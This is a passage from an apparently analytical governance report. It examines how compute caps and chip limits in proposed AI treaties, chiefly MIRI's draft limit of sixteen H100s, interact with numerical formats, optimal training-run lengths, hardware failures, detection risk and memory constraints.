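*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) defines H100-equivalents differently, using 8-bit speed. It divides each chip's speed in the lowest precision the chip supports, down to 8-bit, by the H100's 8-bit speed. It counts 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China as of March 2025, a ratio of nearly eight to one. The ratio between its totals in FLOP/s is less than five to one, probably because those totals are in 16-bit and many Chinese systems used chips without fast 8-bit arithmetic.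 If a treaty used the term without defining it, the two governments could disagree about how to count their chips.

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues use another method to count operations towards the cap. They count either the total operations in the format used or the equivalent number of FP16 operations, whichever is higher, but don't explain how to work out the equivalent. If an 8-bit operation equals half a 16-bit one, as the bit lengths suggest, a run of 10^24 operations in FP8 has an FP16 equivalent of 5 × 10^23, so it counts as the higher figure, 10^24. For a run in a 32-bit format, the FP16 equivalent would be higher than the total, and the developer would have to report that instead.

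The rule prevents a developer from counting operations at less than full weight because they were done in a short format, but it also means that the cap and the chip limit measure different things. An FP4 operation counts in full towards the cap, while TPP gives it a quarter of the weight of an FP16 operation. A cluster with a TPP of 15.84 million, the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, would need 234 days to perform 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilization if its chips reach that TPP in FP16. It would need 117 days if they reach it in FP8, and 58 in FP4. So even with the format settled, a limit written in TPP gets looser when developers move to shorter formats.

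One argument for weighting operations by precision is that less precise operations contribute less to training. If the chip limit uses these weights, the cap should too. If the cap counts every operation equally, so should the limit, and the natural unit for chip speed is dense FLOP/s in the fastest format the chip supports for training.

### Counting chips or counting FLOP/s

A limit stated only as a number of chips works worst, because each generation of chips is faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast in FP4 training as Blackwell, the generation between the H100 and Rubin, so Blackwell's speed is about 10,000 trillion FLOP/s. At 50% utilization, a thousand chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 117 days with H100s in FP8, 23 days with Blackwells in FP4, and less than a week with Rubins in FP4.

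Suppose the regulator instead limits the cluster to 1.98 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the peak speed of 1,000 H100s in FP8. An owner may then have 1,000 H100s, 197 Blackwell chips or 56 Rubins. Each cluster needs about 117 days at 50% utilization, because the number of chips allowed falls as their speed rises.

The table shows what happens when the regulator writes the same limit of 1,000 H100s in different units and a developer then buys Rubins. All times assume 50% utilization.

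| Unit of the limit | Rubins allowed | Time to 10^25 FLOP in FP8 | Time to 10^25 FLOP in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,000 | 13 days | 6.6 days |
| FLOP/s in FP16 | 247 | 54 days | 27 days |
| TPP, highest value in any format | 113 | 117 days | 59 days |
| FLOP/s in the fastest format | 56 | 236 days | 118 days |

Only the bottom row keeps the intended 117 days in the worst case. The FP4 column assumes that a developer can do nearly all the heavy arithmetic in 4-bit precision and still reach half the peak speed. Nvidia lists the FP4 speed as a training figure, but DeepSeek reached only 17% of the peak in FP8, and FP4 is harder to train in. Lower utilization would lengthen all the times in the column without changing the ratios between them. If FP4 proves unsuitable for large runs, the FP8 column applies, and a limit in TPP would be enough.

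A limit in FLOP/s takes more work to administer, because the inspector must identify each chip and look up its dense peak. It also hurts users who gain nothing from short number formats. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, and Nvidia lists 33 trillion FLOP/s in that format for a Rubin and 34 trillion for the H100's ordinary circuits. A laboratory that replaced 1,000 H100s with the 56 Rubins allowed under the limit would lose about 95% of its 64-bit speed.

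## How long a run do published chip limits allow before the cap is reached?

The implied run length is the time a cluster at the chip limit needs to reach the training cap. The limit enforces the cap only if no developer would train for that long. For the published proposals, the implied run length ranges from days to decades. Some of the computing speeds in these proposals were never meant to limit training, so the purpose of each one matters as well as its implied run length.

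### Sixteen chips and two years

MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and lets owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips work in FP8 at 50% utilization. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. One H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s.
2. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 1.37 × 10^21 FLOP per day.
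3. They reach 10^22 FLOP, the line above which a run needs approval, in 7.3 days.
4. They reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap, in 731 days, or two years.

Scher and colleagues accept that people could feasibly use undeclared chips to reach 10^22. The chip limit therefore does nothing to enforce the approval requirement, and a chip owner who ignored that requirement could train a new model of that size every week. They write that reaching 10^24 would be "somewhat impractical", which is a weaker claim than the "infeasibly slow" in their notes on the treaty's definitions.

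Money would not stop a small company. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, and sixteen H100s cost about half that in 2025. The main obstacle is the wait, which depends on the assumed chip speed:

| Cluster and settings | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 H100s, FP16, 40% utilization | 5 years |
| 16 H100s, FP8, 50% (the draft's assumption) | 2 years |
| 16 H100s, FP8, 75% | 16 months |
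| 16 H100s, FP8, 100% | 1 year |
| 3 Rubins, FP8, 50% | 14 months |
| 3 Rubins, FP4, 50% | 7 months |

H100s would take at least a year to reach the cap, even if they ran at their full theoretical speed throughout. Rubins could reach it sooner. If inspectors count H100-equivalents in FP16, as the draft's wording allows, an owner could keep three Rubins. These would reach the cap in seven months if a developer could train in 4-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed. The two-year figure therefore holds only if the treaty rules out counting in FP16.

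### Why sixteen

Scher and colleagues chose sixteen chips as a compromise between what a small cluster can train and what inspectors can find, rather than calculating the number from a maximum run length. They kept that number and both FLOP thresholds in the 2026 conference version of the draft.

They judge that small-scale training probably poses minimal risk, and they count as small-scale whatever sixteen H100s can do within a realistic time, but they don't say how long that is. Sixteen H100s perform 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 7% of the cap, in the 54 days DeepSeek spent on pre-training, and they reach the cap in two years.

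The judgement also depends on the treaty's ban on research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. They point out that the largest cluster a regulator could safely leave unmonitored would shrink at the same rate. If sixteen chips were safe when the treaty took effect and research continued at this pace, only five would be safe a year later and fewer than two after two years.

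A limit of sixteen H100s would affect few private owners. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so an owner could keep two servers in a building but not three. Scher and colleagues note that very few individuals own this much hardware and that a few old gaming consoles would not exceed the limit.

A lower limit would restrict training further but would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They describe even a limit of 16 chips as challenging, and say they chose it partly because lower limits would be less and less feasible.

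### Finding clusters before they reach the cap

An appendix to the draft sets out a schedule for finding the world's clusters. It lists the time each size of cluster needs to reach 10^24 FLOP alongside the date by which authorities should have registered it:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
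| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 days | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The scheduled dates closely follow the run lengths. If the authorities keep to the schedule, they find a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips about two days before it could finish an illegal run, and a cluster of 100 about two weeks before. The largest clusters are an exception, since 100,000 chips could pass the cap in under three hours, but they are the hardest to hide.

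The implied run length is more practical as a deadline for inspectors than as a measure of how long a developer would be willing to wait. But the deadline for the smallest illegal clusters conflicts with the treaty text. The appendix allows up to two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, while the treaty text gives governments 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 and move it to a declared facility.

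According to the appendix, satellite images and power monitoring don't help find a group of sixteen chips, which draws only about 11 kilowatts. For domestic searches, Scher and colleagues consider sales records and inspections somewhat useful at this size but not reliable. They have more confidence in mandatory reporting, payments to owners who hand over their chips, sting operations and monitoring of the black market.

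These searches are for clusters above the limit. An owner with exactly sixteen chips has nothing to declare, so no inspection is due by any set date. If the owner starts an illegal run, no one else is required to find it within the two years.

### Eight chips and four years

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggest a lower number in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would make it illegal for an individual to own more than "(say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs from 2024". At the settings in MIRI's draft, eight H100s would take 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. The page gives no training cap, so the four-year figure combines its chip limit with the draft's cap.

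They don't derive the limit of eight chips from a calculation. They argue that humanity shouldn't try to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky, because they believe everyone dies if the limit is too high. A limit that is too low would hold back a few people in interesting projects, and nine H100s would cost at least $270,000 anyway.

This argument supports a low limit, but it would support four chips or one just as well as eight. The difficulty of finding small clusters is a reason not to set the limit too low, because a ban on owning nine H100s doesn't protect anyone if the authorities can't tell who has nine.

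The two proposed limits may converge. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a draft treaty on the book's website, sets its limit at sixteen H100-equivalents but allows that this might have to come down to eight. In MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could make such a cut immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The cut would lapse after thirty days unless the American and Chinese governments approved it.

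### Speeds that were not meant to limit training

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and owners to report clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s or more. A cluster with a maximum of exactly 10^20 FLOP/s would take a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 FLOP at full utilization, and 23 days at 50% utilization.

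The reporting threshold would not have worked as a limit on training, because a cluster with a tenth of the reportable speed could reach 10^26 FLOP in 116 days at full speed, or about eight months at half speed. To keep an unreported cluster from reaching 10^26 FLOP within a year, even at full speed, the government would have had to set the threshold at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly a thirtieth of the actual figure.

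As *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains, the order's thresholds only triggered duties. They did not forbid anyone to build a larger cluster or train a larger model. A developer with a small cluster still had to report a model above 10^26 FLOP, however long the training took. The cluster threshold helped the government identify who could train such a model quickly, which did not require keeping anyone below 10^26 FLOP.

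*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a training cap of 10^27 FLOP and a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. A training run at that speed would reach the cap in 116 days, but the speed limit applies to running models, not training them. It is meant to stop a finished system from operating too quickly. Aguirre calculates the speed by dividing the computation that goes into each new output of an AI system by the time since the previous output. A developer could train on a faster cluster and then run the model more slowly, so the 116-day figure can't be used to judge how well the training cap would hold.

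A lower figure in the same essay is closer to a chip limit. Aguirre would require chips in any high-speed cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. That speed is about the peak of 500 H100s in FP8. A cluster just below the threshold would need about 32 years at full speed to reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. The threshold allows some thirty times as many H100s as MIRI's draft, but the implied run is still far longer because Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher.

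Aguirre also uses 10^18 FLOP/s as a reporting threshold for running models, alongside 10^25 FLOP for training. In a footnote, he estimates that the two together correspond to about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, computing for several months. Dividing 10^25 by 10^18 gives 116 days at full speed. A cluster just too slow to need the governor's permission could pass 10^25 FLOP within months, but could not pass 10^27 within any period that matters to a developer.

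### Is sixteen too strict?

The main objection to MIRI's limit is that a treaty could apparently allow much larger unmonitored clusters and still keep their owners far from anything dangerous. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and have not caused a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization would need about 2,000 years to match one of those runs.

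The objection can be turned into an alternative limit. Suppose the treaty should keep unmonitored clusters 50 years away from a frontier model, and better algorithms cut the compute needed to train one by a factor of ten, to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster at the limit must then take 50 years to perform that much computation, which allows about 64 H100s.

Part of the gap between 64 and 16 chips comes from the numerical format. MIRI assumes FP8, in which each chip is twice as fast. This halves the 2,000 years to 1,000 and the 64 chips to 32, so on the same settings this version of the objection supports a limit only twice MIRI's.

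The treaty has to protect a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times lower than 5 × 10^26. A set of chips that would need 1,000 years to reach the higher figure would therefore reach the cap in two. With 64 H100s, a developer would reach it in six months, and with 32 in a year. Someone who accepts the cap therefore has a good reason to reject the looser chip limits, unless training runs always end before they reach it.

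The reply doesn't show that the cap itself is right. MIRI agrees that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the cap far below them because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because algorithms would improve in the one or two years before a treaty took effect. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right choice is to brake.

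The objection allows for a tenfold improvement in algorithms over 50 years, but at the rate MIRI cites, a factor of three per year, that improvement would take just over two years. The limit of 64 would therefore soon be out of date unless the research ban worked. MIRI's margin of 500 would last less than six years at the same rate. If the ban did work, MIRI's cap could be much stricter than necessary, and it would have to be justified as a precaution because the danger level is unknown.

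The objection is also stricter than it needs to be, because it is based on a training run as long as the ban. A treaty might last 50 years, but a chip limit only has to keep the longest run anyone would actually attempt under the cap. If that run lasted five years, the same reasoning would allow 320 H100s in FP8 instead of 32. Likewise, if nobody would train for longer than six months, a limit of about 64 chips would protect the 10^24 cap, and MIRI's limit of 16 would restrict owners for no benefit.

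### Implied run lengths compared

The rows with limits of 8 and 16 chips assume H100s in FP8 at 50% utilization. The other rows assume full theoretical speed, so their times would double at 50% utilization.

| Proposal | Total, in FLOP | Speed or chip limit | Implied run length | Was the speed meant to limit training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, approval line | 10^22 | 16 H100-equivalents | 7.3 days | Not at this total |
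| Scher and colleagues, cap | 10^24 | 16 H100-equivalents | 2 years | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 10^24 (MIRI's cap) | 8 H100s | 4 years | Yes, but they give no cap |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 10^20 FLOP/s | 11.6 days | No, it triggered reports |
| Aguirre, caps | 10^27 | 10^20 FLOP/s | 116 days | No, it limits running models |
| Aguirre, reporting lines | 10^25 | 10^18 FLOP/s | 116 days | No, it triggers reports |
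| Aguirre, cap and permission line | 10^27 | 10^18 FLOP/s | 32 years | Partly, since faster clusters need permission to continue |

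## How long can a training run last?

No training run in Epoch AI's public list of notable models has lasted a year, and most have taken less than four months. MIRI's limit of 16 chips relies on runs being short, because 16 H100s reach MIRI's compute cap in two years. Long runs have an economic disadvantage, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. But this disadvantage shrinks as AI progress slows, so it would be smallest under a treaty that halts progress. The remaining obstacles would be breakdowns, which are rare on small clusters, and the risk of discovery.

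### Run lengths on record

The table gives some of the longest runs in Epoch AI's list, with GPT-3 for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute, in FLOP | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI | 2019 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 296 days |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 days |
| EXAONE 4.0 | LG AI Research | 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 days |
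| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 days |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 days |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 days |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 days |

The list ends in July 2025, so it doesn't cover the models of 2026. It also gives 272 days for DreamerV3, a system that learned to play games. Spread over 272 days, that run's compute averages less than a tenth of one V100's peak speed, so the figure may be the combined time of many short runs.

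A shorter run can use more compute than a longer one. Grok 3 took half as long as Falcon-180B but used 92 times as much compute, because xAI had far more chips and they were faster. Still, Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020, based on 38 models that were each among the five largest when they came out.

The longest run in the list is that of OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training as a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The system trained for only 180 of those 296 days, because the team sometimes had to restart or go back to an earlier version.

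During those ten months, the team kept changing the training code, the model's size and the game features it could handle, and the game's publisher kept changing the rules. Starting again after each change would have cost too much. Instead, the team used a method it called surgery. In the simplest case, this meant building a new network, possibly with more parameters, that chose the same actions as the old one in every situation, and then continuing training from there. The team did this more than twenty times, about once every two weeks. It moved OpenAI Five to a new version of the game eight days before the model beat the world champions.

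OpenAI trained for so long because it had already committed most of the project's computing power to this one model. OpenAI wrote that it increased the total computing power used for training "in the only way available to us: training for longer". A developer at a chip limit could likewise increase the total only by training for longer. The extra months were worthwhile for OpenAI because the final version beat the previous summer's version in 99.9% of games.

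### Why a later start can be better

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out how long a developer should train to get the best model by a given date. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to work, but starting later lets the developer buy faster chips for the same money, spend a larger budget and use better algorithms. In the basic version of the argument, the developer can't change the chips, budget or algorithms once the run has started.

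The calculation uses continuous growth rates. If something grows by a factor of 3 a year, its continuous rate is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, and after t years it has grown by e^(1.10t). Let g be the sum of the continuous rates for hardware, spending and algorithms. The best run length follows in four steps:

1. If the deadline is D and the run lasts T years, it starts at D − T.
2. The cluster and methods available at that date have a useful speed proportional to e^(g(D − T)), where better algorithms count as extra speed.
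3. The value of the run is that speed multiplied by its length, T × e^(g(D − T)). For a fixed deadline, this is proportional to T × e^(−gT).
4. The derivative of T × e^(−gT) is (1 − gT) × e^(−gT), which is positive for short runs, negative for long ones and zero at T = 1/g.

The best length for a training run is 1/g, where g is the combined rate at which chips, budgets and methods improve. If that rate is 1% a day, the best length is 100 days. Starting a 100-day run one day earlier adds about 1% to the training time but makes the run about 1% slower, so the developer gains nothing.

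A training run twice as long as the best length still has 74% of the best run's value, and one three times as long has 41%. A developer with a reason to start early might accept such a loss.

Sevilla and colleagues took their growth rates from data available in 2022: 0.28 for hardware, 1.03 for spending and 0.54 for algorithms. The table gives their results after several corrections.

| What improves over time | Chips fixed at the start | New chips added during the run |
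|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years | Not calculated |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years | Not calculated |
| Hardware and spending | 9.1 months | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 6.5 months | 10.2 months |

If a developer can add chips during a run, it gains nothing by waiting for a larger budget, because it can spend new money on chips for the run already under way. Growth in spending then doesn't affect the best length unless algorithms also improve. Sevilla and colleagues assume that the algorithms stay fixed even when the chips change, which is why the bottom right figure is much smaller than the one above it.

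The headline result of *The longest training run* (2022), that large runs are likely to last less than 14 or 15 months, comes from the row for hardware and algorithms. An early copy gave 2.5 months for all three factors together, which Epoch AI corrected to 6.5 months in June 2023. Epoch AI added the 10.2-month case in May 2026. It separately revised the headline case, using growth of 1.35× a year for hardware and 3× a year for algorithms. This gave 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, and Epoch AI expected the longest frontier runs to reach that length around 2027.

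Developers don't seem to plan their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 test of the theory on 95 runs, found that the average run used chips two and a half years out of date. People associated with the research group EleutherAI said they and others gave little thought to delaying a run for better hardware. The longest run in the sample lasted six months. This was consistent with all but the shortest of the limits then published, but many other theories would also predict runs of less than a year. In a reply, Sevilla agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected about a year to be the maximum while chips and algorithms improve at their recent pace.

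### The limit at 2026 rates of progress

Suppose computation per dollar grows 1.37× a year, algorithmic efficiency 3× and spending 3.5×. The equivalent continuous growth rates are 0.315, 1.099 and 1.253 per year, which add up to 2.667. The best run length is 1/2.667 years, or 4.5 months.

The figures for hardware and spending are close to those in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, which gives 3.5× for training costs and 1.49× for chip performance per dollar. Its likely range for chips is 1.36× to 1.66×, so 1.37× is at the low end. Most of the improvement came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Using 1.49× instead shortens the best run only slightly, to 4.4 months.

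Growth in spending has a larger effect. Training costs have grown 3.5× a year, but part of that growth comes from longer runs and shouldn't count as a benefit of waiting. Dividing by the 1.4× annual growth in run length leaves 2.5×, which gives a best run length of about 5 months. Epoch AI also expects investment in computing power to grow more slowly, because each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time it takes to build and equip a project. If spending stopped growing altogether, the best length would be 8 months.

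Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls, vary much more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several, including a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2–6× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability and estimates about 6×, or 9× among the models with the best algorithms. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses 10× once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The highest estimate, 60×, is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reaches each level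 of capability with the least compute.

With hardware at 1.49× and spending at 3.5×, these estimates give the following run lengths:

| Source | Algorithmic progress per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, language models | 2.7× | 4.5 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 3.5 months |
| Ho | 10× | 3.0 months |
| MIRI | 60× | 2.1 months |

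Even the highest estimate only halves the run length, because the formula uses the logarithm of the growth factor. At any of these rates, a two-year run would be a poor choice for a company that can buy more chips.

The estimates differ partly because some improvements work better in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new designs at different scales and finds that the gain at 10^16 FLOP may have been only 20× in ten years, or about 1.35× a year. A cluster at MIRI's limit of sixteen H100s performs 10^16 operations in less than a second, so that low figure doesn't apply to its training runs. According to Ho, the same study implies 2.23× a year at 10^23 FLOP, which is much nearer the cap. He treats this result with caution because it depends on experiments with less than 10^18 FLOP. He also thinks much of the measured progress comes from better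 training data, including data that existing models generate.

### What a chip limit and a halt change

A developer at a chip limit gains less by waiting than a company that can expand. A larger budget doesn't help, because the developer already has as many chips as the rule allows. If the limit is in FLOP/s, faster chips don't help either, because the rule allows fewer of them. Better algorithms are then the only reason to start later. If they improve by 3× a year, the best run lasts 10.9 months, compared with 4.4 months when spending and hardware also grow.

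The table shows the best run length when only algorithms improve, and how much compute sixteen H100s perform in that time at MIRI's settings.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Best run length | Training compute on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5.2 months | 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 3× | 10.9 months | 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 2× | 17 months | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 1.5× | 2.5 years | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1.1× | 10 years | 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
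| None | No limit | No limit |

For a developer who wants the best model by a fixed date, the best run reaches MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP once algorithmic progress falls to about 1.65× a year. The developer has a reason to stop short of the cap if progress is faster than that, and to exceed it if progress is slower.

A halt is meant to slow algorithmic progress, which would weaken the economic limit on run length. MIRI's draft bans the relevant research, and MIRI expects inspectors to allow only algorithms that existed before the agreement in the runs they monitor and to report newer ones as violations. If the ban held progress to 1.1× a year, the economic limit would rise to about ten years, far beyond the two years that sixteen chips need.

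Sevilla and colleagues justify the fixed deadline by imagining many laboratories that start at different times, so a run of the wrong length produces a model that others have already surpassed. Under an effective halt, a secret developer would also have few rivals, if any, and could finish late with less risk of being surpassed.

If the halt fails and algorithms keep improving quickly, developers have a reason to keep their runs short, but the cap gives less protection. Suppose a developer with sixteen H100s wants a model in two years, and algorithms improve by 3× a year. Starting immediately would lead to an illegal run of 10^24 FLOP. Waiting 13 months and then training for 11 would use less than half as much compute, which keeps the run below the cap. But because the algorithms have improved, the model would be as good as one trained with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP using the original methods, and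 therefore more capable than the one from the illegal run.

The case for waiting also depends on how much the developer can change during a run. OpenAI's team carried a partly trained model through more than twenty changes, including changes to its design. If a developer could adopt every new method mid-run, starting early would have no disadvantage and the economic limit would disappear. But Berner and colleagues mention many failed attempts, so some methods would probably still require a fresh start. The limit is therefore weaker than the formula suggests, even when algorithms improve quickly.

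### Breakdowns, old chips and staff

Training runs on large clusters are interrupted often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Over about 885,000 chip-days, that is one interruption per 2,110 chip-days. At the same rate, a cluster of 16 chips would have one about every 130 days, or five or six in two years.

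An older run gives a similar result. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of OPT, an earlier Meta model, whose developers could not train on 128 servers for more than a day or two without a failure. Sixteen H100s usually fill two servers, which at the same rate per server would have one failure every 64 to 128 days. A small developer with poor cooling or an unreliable power supply could have more frequent failures.

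If a training run is interrupted, the developer can resume it from the last saved copy of the model. With one save a day, each interruption wastes at most a day of computation. Six interruptions would waste less than 1% of a two-year run, plus repair time.

Some failures require a new chip. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses an average of one failure per H100 every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. Even if every failure destroyed a chip, a developer with sixteen H100s would need only about six replacements in two years, costing about $156,000 at the 2025 price of $26,000 each. The purchases might attract attention if the authorities monitor chip sales, and any spares at the same site would count towards the limit.

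Chips also become outdated. Recent generations have been used for frontier training for about four years, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the think tank IFP. IFP expects this period to shorten because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year. The period depends on when better chips become available, so it shows how long chips remain competitive rather than how long they can run. A developer who can't expand has less reason to replace a working H100, and would have little reason to if chip development halted.

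Mistakes are a more serious problem than broken chips. If a developer discovers after a year that the training data or settings were wrong, much of the work may be useless. OpenAI Five trained for only 61% of the time between its start and end dates. At that rate, two years of computation would take about 3.3 years. Meta's chips did useful training more than 90% of the time, but its model had a fairly settled design. A cautious developer could copy a published method and test it on smaller models first.

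A long run also needs people who will stay with it. The paper on OpenAI Five has 25 authors, but they were developing new methods and had a far larger system to maintain. During Meta's 54-day period of training on more than 16,000 chips, staff had to intervene substantially only three times. A few people could probably look after sixteen chips. Some might leave before the run ended, though, and they would still know about it.

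### The growing risk of discovery

Each extra month gives inspectors, informants and investigators another chance to find an illegal run. If the chance of discovery is p every month, the chance that the run is still secret after n months is (1 − p)^n. With a 3% chance per month, 91% of three-month runs would escape discovery but only 48% of two-year runs. These percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured how often inspectors would find clusters of this size.

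The risk of discovery acts like a growth rate in the formula for the best run length. If discovery makes the run worthless, the run's expected value is its value when finished multiplied by the chance of finishing undiscovered. This is proportional to T × e^(−(g + h)T), where T is the run's length in years and h is the continuous yearly rate of discovery, so the best length is 1/(g + h). A 3% monthly chance of discovery corresponds to an h of 0.37. With that risk and no algorithmic progress (g = 0), the best run would last 2.7 years instead of having no limit.

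| Chance of discovery per month | Undiscovered after 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Best run length without algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 89% | 79% | 62% | 8.3 years |
| 3% | 91% | 69% | 48% | 23% | 2.7 years |
| 10% | 73% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% | 9.5 months |

Inspectors would have to find such runs at a rate of just over 4% a month to bring the best length below the two years that sixteen H100s need. Penalties for the people involved would lower the rate needed, because the developer would then lose more than the model. But a partly trained model can be useful, and a developer who hides a copy elsewhere may keep it even if inspectors seize the chips.

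A constant monthly risk of detection is also a simplification. The risk may be highest when a secret developer buys the chips or when an employee leaves, and a cluster that has run unnoticed for a year may be unlikely to attract attention in the next. An inspector who finds the sixteen chips still needs evidence of an illegal run, because the cluster itself is legal.

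## Does a small cluster have the memory to train a model at the cap?

Training takes memory as well as time, because the chips must store several numbers for every parameter. Sixteen H100s can hold a model of at most about 80 billion parameters, which is close to the best size for MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. To use 10^25 FLOP on these chips, a developer would have to train a smaller model than ideal and would waste about half of the computation. The run would still be possible, but the 20 years it would take is a much bigger obstacle than the memory limit.

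### Sixteen bytes per parameter

A byte is eight bits, so a 16-bit number takes up two bytes and a 32-bit number four. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, add up what chips store when they train a model with Adam, one of the most popular optimizers. An optimizer is the procedure that decides how far to adjust each parameter at each step. For every parameter, the chips store five numbers:

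| Number | Format | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| The parameter | 16-bit | 2 |
| Its gradient (how the error changes when the parameter changes) | 16-bit | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the parameter, which the optimizer adjusts | 32-bit | 4 |
| Momentum (a running average of past gradients) | 32-bit | 4 |
| Variance (a running average of their squares) | 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

Training a model takes at least 16 bytes of memory per parameter, eight times the two bytes needed to store the finished model in 16-bit precision. The 1.5 billion parameters of the language model GPT-2 fill 3 GB, but training it takes at least 24 GB.

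Engineers still use this figure, for example in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), but it depends on the number formats and the optimizer. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that sixteen H100s have enough memory for a model of at most roughly 91 billion parameters, which works out to 14 bytes per parameter.

### What fits in sixteen H100s

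An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so sixteen have 1,280 GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough for 80 billion parameters.

To use all 1,280 GB for one model, the developer must divide the stored numbers among the chips. In data parallelism, the simplest way of sharing the work, every chip keeps a full copy of these numbers and processes different data. The model could then have only 5 billion parameters, however many H100s the cluster had. A method from Rajbhandari and colleagues removes the duplicates, so that each of sixteen chips stores a sixteenth of the numbers and fetches the rest when it needs them. This increases communication between the chips by about 50%.

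Training also needs memory for working data, mainly the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. For GPT-2, Rajbhandari and colleagues put this at about 60 GB when the chips process 32 passages of about 1,000 tokens at a time. Recalculating most of these results instead of storing them reduces it to about 8 GB. With recalculation, a model of 100 billion parameters needs around 60 GB for working data, or about 5% of the memory of sixteen H100s. Free memory can also be split into pieces too small to use, which in extreme cases made runs fail with more than 30% of the memory still free.

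A model can therefore have at most 80 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. One with 60 billion would leave a quarter of the memory for working data and waste.

### The best model size for a given amount of compute

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best balance. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so a model twice as large should get twice as much data. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter.

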